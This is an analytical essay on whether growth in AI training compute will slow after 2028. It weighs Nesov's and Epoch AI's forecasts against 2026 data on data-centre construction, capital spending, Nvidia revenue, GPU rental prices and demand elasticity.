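When money runs out depends on how fast costs rise. *Slowdown After 2028* relies on three systems, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which projected a $200 billion supercomputer in 2030, covers more than 500. If cost doubles every year, as in the larger study, it rises from $4.5 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2028 and passes $770 billion in 2031 or 2032. The limit would then arrive a year or two later than Nesov's figures imply.

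### What would keep the money coming

The forecast applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Nesov estimates the size of the market from today's technology giants, where a mildly useful product used by everyone in the world brings in roughly $100 billion a year. An AI company of that size could afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for everything else. That buys about 5 gigawatts. In the 2030s the company could reuse its buildings and power supply and slowly reach 10 gigawatts. If AI could do a good part of people's jobs, the relevant market would be the world's wages, tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the spending limit would be far higher.

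Another participant in the discussion thought this market was too speculative to estimate in advance. Investors can see what existing systems earn before they pay for new ones, so it would be more useful to forecast revenue. That seems right, and it would let people check Nesov's condition every year.

A slowdown in compute growth would also take time to affect AI progress. One commenter expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use very large systems. Nesov adds that training runs would probably get longer once new systems stopped making old ones obsolete so quickly, which would soften the slowdown a little. But Nesov also expects training text to run short at about the same time, which would make further compute less valuable.

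### A milder slowdown from the supply side

Romeo, who had proposed counting silicon instead of dollars, replied that growth would stay above Nesov's 1.4 times a year. After both shares stopped rising, chip production could still grow 1.3 times a year and chip efficiency 1.2 times, for a combined 1.56. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years instead of 22. Reaching 1.4 would require production growth to fall to 1.2 and efficiency gains to 1.16, and romeo thought 1.16 was too low.

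The production figure is more doubtful. Growth of 1.3 times a year for 17 years multiplies production by 86. Even if AI used half of all advanced wafers in 2028 and all of them in 2045, total wafer output would have to rise 43-fold in a period when AI is assumed to have disappointed its investors. Romeo conceded that 1.3 might be too optimistic after 2035.

### What chip makers' margins are worth

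Romeo suggested that part of the disagreement came from profit margins. Nesov's dollar figures are based on Nvidia keeping its current margin, but Nvidia would probably have to cut prices if its customers stopped raising their budgets.

In reply, Nesov calculated the most that such cuts could save. For each H100 in a 100,000-chip system, the developer pays about $33,800 for the server, $10,200 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power, a total of $49,000. If 90% of the server price were profit, removing that profit would save about $30,000, or 62% of the total. The same budget would then buy 2.6 times as much compute. Growth of 1.4 times a year produces the same gain in 2.8 years, so this one-time saving would shorten the wait from more than 22 years to just under 20.

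Even 2.8 years is a generous estimate. If the margin is only a quarter of a data centre's cost, as Nesov later wrote, removing it would buy a third more compute, equal to about ten months of growth. Google already avoids much of the margin by designing its own chips. If competition cuts margins before 2029, the extra compute will arrive during the boom, and growth in the following years will look slower by comparison.

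### How both sides reached 1.55

Nesov then dropped the assumption that spending stays completely flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 to 26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Nesov assumed a similar rise after the AI boom, so that the largest AI companies of 2050 could invest three times $140 billion a year. A training system that took two years of that investment would cost $840 billion. Spending six times as much has about the same effect as five years of growth by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the second 2,000-fold gain moves from 2050 to 2045.

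Romeo's figures also led to 2045, and both accepted growth of about 1.55 times a year from 2028 to 2045:

| | First factor | Second factor | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | spending, 1.1 | price-performance, 1.4 | 1.54 |
| romeo | chip production, 1.3 | chip efficiency, 1.2 | 1.56 |

The dot-com analogy is loose. A factor of two in the sixfold rise comes from comparing two years' investment in 2050 with one project in 2028. Without that doubling, the date would be about 2047.

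The two methods also agree despite a dispute about cost. If production grows 1.3 times a year while spending grows only 1.1 times, the cost of each square millimetre of AI silicon, including its share of the data centre, has to fall about 15% a year, reaching a seventeenth of its 2028 level by 2045. But Nesov argued earlier in the exchange that the cost per unit of area probably won't fall, because wafers are getting more complicated to make. If that is right and romeo is right about efficiency, spending growth of 1.1 supports compute growth of only 1.1 × 1.2, or 1.32 times a year. The 1.55 is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but the agreement between the two methods adds little confidence in it.

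It is also an average. Nesov expected "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", followed by faster growth in investment from a lower level, rather than smooth growth. Nesov did not particularly expect AI to fall short commercially, but wrote the forecast because nobody could confidently rule that out.

### The lead-time argument

Epoch AI doubts that investors will make the largest investments all at once. The second phase of xAI's Colossus used nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times as large would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to check the returns after each step before funding the next.

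How long they wait for those returns depends on the lead time, which here means the time from planning an AI model to deploying it. Epoch AI estimates that this gets longer as projects grow:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
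| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025 it estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth after 5.3 years, around 2030. Taking the longer lead times into account, Epoch AI expects OpenAI to reach that amount around 2035.

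Five years is a large delay for less than two tenfold steps, but the waits add up because each step starts only after the previous one has produced results. If the first step adds two years and the second adds three, for example, growth that would have taken 5.3 years takes just over ten. The value of compute then grows about 1.5 times a year on average instead of 2.2. With price-performance improving 1.4 times a year, the amount of compute would still grow about 2.1 times a year, a much gentler slowdown than Nesov's. The largest training runs could avoid this slowdown for another year or two, because developers could give training a larger fraction of their compute.

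Epoch AI raises several objections to its own argument. Investors might not have to wait for deployment if they could predict returns from better benchmarks or from laws relating compute to economic value. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Builders can work much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. A government-backed crash programme or construction robots could also shorten lead times. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but is less sure how large it will be. It puts the increase in lead time at eight months for each tenfold step, but allows that it could be four.

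The table supports both versions. Lead times rise by about two years between $30 million and $30 billion, or about eight months for each tenfold increase. The figure of a full year per tenfold increase depends on the last row, where developers need new chip factories.

A more basic problem is that long lead times don't slow growth by themselves. A company that starts a two-year project every year, each 2.2 times as large as the last, still grows by a factor of 2.2 a year. Growth slows while lead times are getting longer, or if investors wait for one project's results before paying for the next. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that investors wait.

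### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

Epoch AI's own economic model, *GATE*, gives a very different answer. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the model is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. A single planner, rather than investors in the usual sense, chooses how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task.

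The result is so large because full automation would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all that work at negligible cost, spending $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by six months would roughly break even. This is why investment stays high despite the model's steep penalty on rapid construction.

To make the planner more cautious, Potlogea and Ho had it ignore most of the benefit that research brings to others and allow for a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. The planner's investment fell to about 15% of world output, or $16 trillion. Actual AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons for the gap, including expected regulation, taxes and the cost of robots for physical work, but they can't say which matters most. They take the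 model as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

Epoch AI's lead-time article calls the $25 trillion result dubious and notes that the model does not explicitly include delays like those in the table. Epoch AI had already called a similar figure unrealistic when it released *GATE*, and had advised against reading the results as precise predictions. The model does not reliably predict what investors will do next year, but it is more useful for assessing Nesov's condition. It suggests that if investors became convinced that AI could replace most labour, $770 billion for one system would no longer look like a limit.

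### Spending has kept to the trend

Nesov's forecast for 2026 was close on compute. In June, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would reach a million H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, almost exactly what Nesov had assumed. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 allowing for errors in the data.

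The cost was probably higher than Nesov thought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, a million H100-equivalents of GB200s cost about $36 billion, compared with Nesov's $22 to 28 billion. New Carlisle, the Amazon site that Anthropic uses, had already opened and was in the same range. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

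The same method raises the cost of the 2024 system from $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion, so cost still grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year between the two systems. Extending this growth from the higher costs gives about $200 billion for 2028 and $1.1 trillion for 2030. Developers would reach any fixed spending limit about five months sooner than Nesov calculated.

AI companies have not yet reached a financing limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* discusses total AI investment of over $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Present spending of nearly $1 trillion a year would support nine or ten companies at the $100 billion that Nesov thought a mildly useful AI could sustain, so investors are already funding AI on the expectation that it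 will be more than mildly useful.

Growth in the size of single sites may slow first. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to set the record at the start of 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is only a month or two behind Nesov's trend, well within the error of such estimates. But Nesov projected a system for 2028 equivalent to 15 million H100s, four times as many, and a site that large would probably have to be under construction by now to open before 2029. In 2025, Nesov noticed that there was too little talk of 5-gigawatt sites for 2028, and thought 2 gigawatts more likely for that year, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031.

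A newer forecast counts the power a developer could give to pretraining, the first large stage of training, whether or not it is all at one site. Nesov (2026), in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, assumes three months of training in 8-bit arithmetic, mostly on systems finished the year before:

| Model of | Power for pretraining, gigawatts | FLOP | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | |
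| 2027 | 1 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 |
| 2029 | 5 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4.0 |
| 2030 | 7 | 10²⁹ | 1.3 |
| 2031 | 11 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 |

Growth averages 3.9 times a year up to the 2029 model and 1.7 times a year after it. The slowdown still begins after the systems of 2028, as in Nesov's original forecast, but for a different reason. In the new forecast, developers keep spending more, and the 5 gigawatts used for the 2029 model would cost about $220 billion at Epoch AI's price, well above the $140 billion that had seemed borderline. Growth falls because Nesov ties each company's capacity after 2027 to SemiAnalysis's estimate of the world's AI compute, which limits each company to 17 gigawatts in 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030.

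The jump in the 2029 model depends partly on number formats. Nvidia's Rubin does 4.4 times as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, when the usual ratio is 2. At 16 bits, the same 5 gigawatts would provide less than half the speed that Nesov projected in 2025 for a 2028 system, so by that measure the slowdown comes sooner.

### Building times have not lengthened as predicted

The slowdown expected from lead times had not appeared in OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity more than tripled that year, to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's trend had the value of its compute growing 2.2 times a year even without delays. That capacity was worth $57 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt, if the capacity figure covers whole facilities, or $84 billion at $44 billion per gigawatt, if it covers only computing equipment. The trend without delays, starting from $15 billion, reaches that range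 only in 2027. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2 times a year from its actual value at the end of 2025, it would be worth a trillion dollars in 2029.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI did not build or pay for all of this itself. Cloud companies and specialist builders work on several sites at once, and they sign contracts before anyone knows what the previous site earned. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of over $400 billion. Commitments on that scale suggest that investors are not waiting for each step to pay off before funding the next.

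Large sites have also been built faster than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI's data, xAI's Colossus 2 had no working capacity in February 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents that October, and is projected to have 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI had assumed that a site in this price range would take two to three years or more, but this one would take less than a year and a half. Hyperion may be early as well. The lead-time article gave late 2029 or 2030, and Quartz gives 2030 for the first 2 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's site data suggest that by January 2028 Hyperion will have capacity that would need nearly 2 gigawatts of Rubins.

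The record-setting sites are the fastest, so they are a poor guide to the average construction time. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI infers many of these dates from satellite images and permits, and assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. A difference of a few months between two sites may therefore not reflect a real difference in construction time.

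Delays increased in 2026. In July, Patrizio warned that as much as half of the data center capacity due that year could be late (*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, 2026). In October, 정 cited a Financial Times report that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused during the year (*美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, 2026). Problems with power and permits held up some Stargate sites, and Oracle warned its partners in New Mexico that electricity might arrive late, though Oracle kept the planned opening date. Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with Nscale if the British company can't finance its West Virginia site or misses the delivery deadline.

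These problems fit Epoch AI's argument better than the record sites do, but they have not yet produced the slowdown Epoch AI predicted. A count of troubled projects is also hard to interpret without the number that went ahead, and developers often propose more sites than they expect to finish. Late 2027 will be a clearer test, because Epoch AI expects the next record sites to open then. If Hyperion and its rivals open a year late, the record for a single site will have stayed roughly the same for more than two years.

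Chip factories are the exception, because the wait for new ones has begun earlier than expected. Epoch AI expected developers to need new advanced factories once one of them had invested about $300 billion in compute, and noted that several developers would have to share the output. Together, developers had filled TSMC's N3 lines by 2026, before any of them had invested that much. A new factory takes four to five years, so one that companies started planning in 2026 would begin production in 2030 or 2031.

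## Market evidence on whether demand is levelling off

A chip factory that companies began planning in 2026 will need customers in 2031, so its owners have to judge whether demand for AI will still be growing by then. If demand levelled off, cloud companies would have idle chips and would cut rental prices to attract customers. Prices would probably fall most for the oldest chips, because they use the most electricity per calculation. Buyers would postpone or cancel orders, and some months later revenue would stop growing at chipmakers and AI developers. Most of the data from autumn 2026 suggest that demand is still growing, but spending on tokens has stalled in one market, and lenders are financing more of the new data centres.

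### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, also tracks how their plans for the year have changed, in billions of dollars:

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
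| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft made the only cut since July, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it lacked customers. The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, about 37% more than in 2026. That would be much slower growth than in the third quarter, and part of the increase would go to higher memory prices.

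The slowdown may already have begun, since the October plans leave roughly $205 to $225 billion of spending for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. That estimate could be too low, because Amazon's plan counts only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases.

Google has also signed contracts for future purchases worth $924 billion, more than four years of its capital spending at the 2026 rate. These contracts are good evidence of what Google expects, but they can't show whether customers will use the capacity.

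### More of the money is borrowed

The four companies have little spare cash. Their free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest four quarters, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Raising capital spending to a trillion dollars would take about $270 billion more than in 2026, and that money would have to come from higher earnings or from lenders. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) calls demand hot and the spending "monstrous", and Fitzgerald notes that Amazon's results disappointed Wall Street.

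*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about two-fifths of the four companies' capital spending. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls.

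Meta's new sites in Louisiana and Texas show why outsiders struggle to add up the debts. Meta will pay a fifth of the sites' expected $41 billion cost and lease the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. The leases are long-term obligations much like loans, but they may not appear in Meta's capital spending.

A shortage of credit could stop growth in chip sales even if customers wanted more computing. Nvidia's revenue would then flatten, just as it would if demand had saturated. Analysts could use rental prices to distinguish the two cases, because prices would probably stay level or rise if buyers could not finance new chips, and fall if nobody needed them.

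### Nvidia's sales and promises

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of this, up 110%. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group nearly tripled, raising its share of data-centre revenue from 31% to 44%, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew about 71%. Demand has become broader, but many of the new buyers have weaker finances than Google or Microsoft and would struggle sooner if lenders became more cautious.

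Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, which has an extra week, so sales per week would rise only about 4%. Total revenue grew 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia often beats its own guidance, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, attributes the slower growth to limited supply. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reports that she expects supply to remain the bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028.

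Nvidia has since raised its forecast for revenue growth that year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute, as in the long-run trend, Nvidia would sell about 2.45 times as much compute as the year before. The real figure will probably be lower. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year, so some of the extra revenue may come from higher chip prices.

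Nvidia is betting heavily that its sales will keep growing. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. Nvidia will use up the components much sooner if sales grow as planned, but would have far too many if sales stayed flat.

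Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own money, because Nvidia promises money to companies that then buy its chips. Critics call this circular financing. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which $150 billion is outside the supply contracts. EconoTimes lists $102 billion in data-centre leases and agreements with cloud providers. If the whole $150 billion came back as chip orders within a year, it would account for about a third of data-centre sales at the current rate. That is a generous upper limit, since such agreements usually run for several years, but it is too large to ignore. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) describes the original August forecast of 70% growth as an attempt to silence these critics.

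### Rental prices of older chips

Cloud companies rarely disclose how many of their chips are idle, so rental prices are the best substitute. The table lists these prices in dollars per chip per hour. The September prices come from the trading platform Ornn, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives the cloud company Nebius's list prices before and after an increase, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the November prices.

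| Chip | Early September | Nebius list price, before and after 1 October | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.28 | 3.85 → 4.50 | 2.95 |
| H200 | 4.56 | 4.50 → 5.40 | 6.88 |
| B200 | 6.75 | 7.15 → 8.50 | 9.52 |
| B300 | – | 7.85 → 9.50 | 10.85 |

The rental price of an H100 rose 22% in the month to early September, as companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips rented older ones. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and a chip that old would normally be losing value quickly. At $2.95 an hour, an H100 rented around the clock earns about $25,800 a year, more than half of the $45,000 that Nesov counted for each chip in a new system in 2024. These figures count against the investor Michael Burry's 2025 argument that technology companies were inflating their profits by writing off AI chips too slowly.

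The apparent fall in the H100's rental price since September may not be real, because the measures differ. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The market is also thin. Ornn's price moved between the mid-$2 range and over $3 within 30 days, and the H200's price rose 14.7% in one week of November.

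Even allowing for this noise, the H100 has become cheaper to rent relative to newer chips. Its rental price fell from about half that of a B200 in September to less than a third in November. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, and by November it cost 2.3 times as much to rent. Renters were evidently limited more by memory than by arithmetic speed, which fits the growing use of agents and long documents.

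These prices mostly reflect the part of the market outside the largest cloud companies. The biggest developers get most of their capacity through long contracts, so a surplus could build up under those contracts for some time before the chips' owners offered them to others.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Its computing capacity grew in almost the same proportion, so revenue per gigawatt stayed at about $10 billion despite the rapid building. This could mean that OpenAI sold all the capacity it could get, or that it bought capacity to match its sales, so the ratio alone doesn't prove a shortage.

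Anthropic has grown even faster. Its sales rose 13.6-fold, according to figures that Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, takes from its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Tunguz compares this with customers of Ramp, a business payments company, who used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. Anthropic's faster growth therefore probably came partly from rivals' customers, and the 4.7-fold rise in spending may be a better guide to business demand as a whole.

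The clearest slowdown is on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid token use there rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the last four weeks of that period, however, token use rose 39% and spending did not rise. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that monthly spending growth dropped from 40% in October to 8% in November.

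One month of flat spending in a market as small as OpenRouter's is weak evidence of saturation. OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from AI companies. Its users can also switch models easily, so they respond to price cuts sooner than companies with long contracts do. If spending on OpenRouter stayed flat for two or three quarters and then slowed among Ramp's customers too, the evidence would be much stronger.

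### What adoption figures miss

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). The share is over 60% among computing and publishing firms but is rising only gradually overall.

The survey's adoption rate does not measure how much computing businesses use. AT&T's token use more than tripled when it introduced systems of several agents, but a survey would have counted AT&T as one user before and after. If every other US business adopted AI and used as much as current users do, business use would quadruple. Ramp's customers increased their token use by more than that without universal adoption. The survey also leaves out consumers, foreign companies and the computing that AI developers use for their own research.

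Profits are a bigger worry. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This figure also counts companies rather than dollars, so firms that already benefited could have made large gains without changing it. But most companies cannot yet show a gain that would justify spending more per user. Fortune reported in June that experts said "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, was over at companies like Meta. Employers that once encouraged heavy use had started to ask what they got for it.

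### When cheaper AI raises compute use

Falling costs can raise or lower the demand for chips. Meta expects to make its AI model Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If a tenfold gain came entirely from using less computing per request, a fivefold rise in requests would halve the number of chips Muse needs, and a twentyfold rise would double it.

For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, the remaining factor of 9.3 comes from models and software that need less computing for the same task. Suppose sellers pass on the whole saving. A price elasticity of e then means:

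tasks bought = 13^e

compute used = 13^e ÷ 9.3

money spent = 13^e ÷ 13

Each entry in the table is the amount after one year as a multiple of the amount before:

| Elasticity | Tasks | Compute | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 22 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 47 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Spending falls when elasticity is below 1, but compute use falls only when elasticity is below about 0.87, because a dollar buys more computing each year. With costs falling this fast, an increase in elasticity from 0.8 to 1.2 turns a shrinking market for compute into one that more than doubles every year.

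OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. These numbers overstate the effect of price because they also include customers who came for better models. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi estimates an elasticity of almost exactly one and finds that price explains only 18% of the changes in a given model's token use.

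OpenAI's discounts from 27 July to 14 August 2026 came closer to an experiment, because they applied to two models, Terra and Luna, but not to a third, Sol. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol rose only 1.1-fold. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers, so part of the increase was due to customers switching to OpenAI.

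*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) concludes that cheaper tokens alone won't pay for the industry's capital spending, because prices fall about as fast as volume rises. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. If its cost per token had fallen 13-fold a year, or 169-fold over the two years, its total cost of processing them would only have roughly doubled. Google's quarterly capital spending more than doubled in the last year alone.

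The comparison is loose, since benchmark scores and tokens measure different things, but it suggests that most of the new capacity is not for serving old capabilities to more people. Google also trains larger models, runs more demanding ones and rents computing to other companies. Epoch AI's 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of ability, whereas many customers want the best model available and give it harder work each time it improves. Demand for chips therefore depends on continued progress in AI. If new models stopped opening up new uses, growth in use would come only from falling prices, and with an elasticity near 1, spending would stop growing.

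### The telecoms boom

The companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s also had fast-growing demand, and forecast far more. WorldCom, which carried much of the internet's traffic, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.6-fold a year. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998. That year Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic was only doubling each year. Traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate briefly in 1995 and 1996, and forecasters kept extrapolating from that exceptional period.

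Building for the faster rate for two years would multiply capacity by 158, while traffic would grow only fourfold. Traffic, doubling every year, would then take more than five more years to fill the network.

American telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, much of it borrowed. Yearly investment peaked in 2000 at a little over 1% of GDP and had roughly halved by 2003. Less than a tenth of the fibre was in use, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Demand never levelled off. Internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout, but spending collapsed because demand grew more slowly than the builders had assumed. Spending on AI chips could collapse in the same way if buyers plan for compute use to grow 2.5-fold a year and it grows 1.5-fold.

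AI companies seem less exposed to this mistake. Customers are paying more to rent four-year-old chips, whereas the price of network capacity was already falling steeply before the telecoms crash. Chip supply also limits overbuilding, because developers can't install more chips than TSMC and the memory makers produce.

In other ways AI companies are more exposed than telecoms companies were. AI capital spending is about 2% of GDP, nearly twice the telecoms peak. A 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a task could create spare capacity faster than better fibre equipment did. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent their customers money to buy equipment, and lost much of it when those customers failed. Nvidia's commitments to its customers carry a similar risk, though Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was.

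### Orders are not use

Shortages inflate orders beyond what buyers need. A company that needs 100 racks and expects to receive half of what it asks for may order 200, or order 100 from each of two suppliers. When supply catches up, it cancels the extra 100. Its orders then fall by half, although it still needs 100 racks.

Orders can overstate demand, as they did for Cisco, the largest maker of internet equipment, in 2001. Customers had waited months for its products and ordered more than they needed, and Cisco had stocked up on components to match. Its revenue fell 30% from one quarter to the next, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments and could end up in the same position if some of its customers have ordered twice. For the same reason, full order books at ASML and TSMC are weaker evidence of demand than customers paying to use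 chips.

Many of the people who describe demand benefit when it sounds strong. Kress gave the 75% forecast at an investor conference, cloud companies are selling bonds, and Anthropic's sales figures come from a document written to sell shares. Falsifying such a document carries legal risk, so the reported revenue is probably accurate. Forecasts warrant more doubt, as do companies' claims about how much more they could sell if they had the chips.

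Payments are harder to exaggerate than orders, so H100 rental prices and spending by Ramp's customers are better evidence of demand than any order book. Nvidia sold $20 billion worth of Rubin systems in their first quarter on the market, and many more will arrive in 2027. If customers have ordered more than they need, H100 rental prices should fall sharply as the new systems come into service, probably months before Nvidia reports any cancelled orders.

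## How much of the supply reaches a frontier developer

Even if demand stays strong, the compute one developer can use for training depends on how chips are allocated as well as how many are made. TSMC divides its wafers among chip designers, who sell most of the finished chips to cloud companies. The cloud companies rent them to developers, and each developer divides its capacity among serving users, running experiments and training new models.

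### Early orders win the wafers

When wafers are scarce, the designer that commits first gets most of them. Nvidia did so with N3 by placing binding orders early, when Google and Amazon were still cautious and some of their chips were late. Patel's interviewer, citing SemiAnalysis, put Nvidia's share of N3 at over 70% by 2027, and Patel did not dispute it.

Google's experience shows that a developer that orders late may get few extra chips. According to Patel, Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely because it had agreed to sell a million TPU v7 chips to Anthropic. Gemini 3 then brought Google many more users, and Google asked TSMC for more wafers. TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Patel says this account is a reconstruction from wafer orders and data-centre contracts.

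A later deal supports the claim that Google ran short. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to rent 110,000 processors from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. That is about $11.50 an hour per processor, more than the market price of a B300 in late November. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, so it would be unlikely to pay a rival that much if it could get enough chips of its own.

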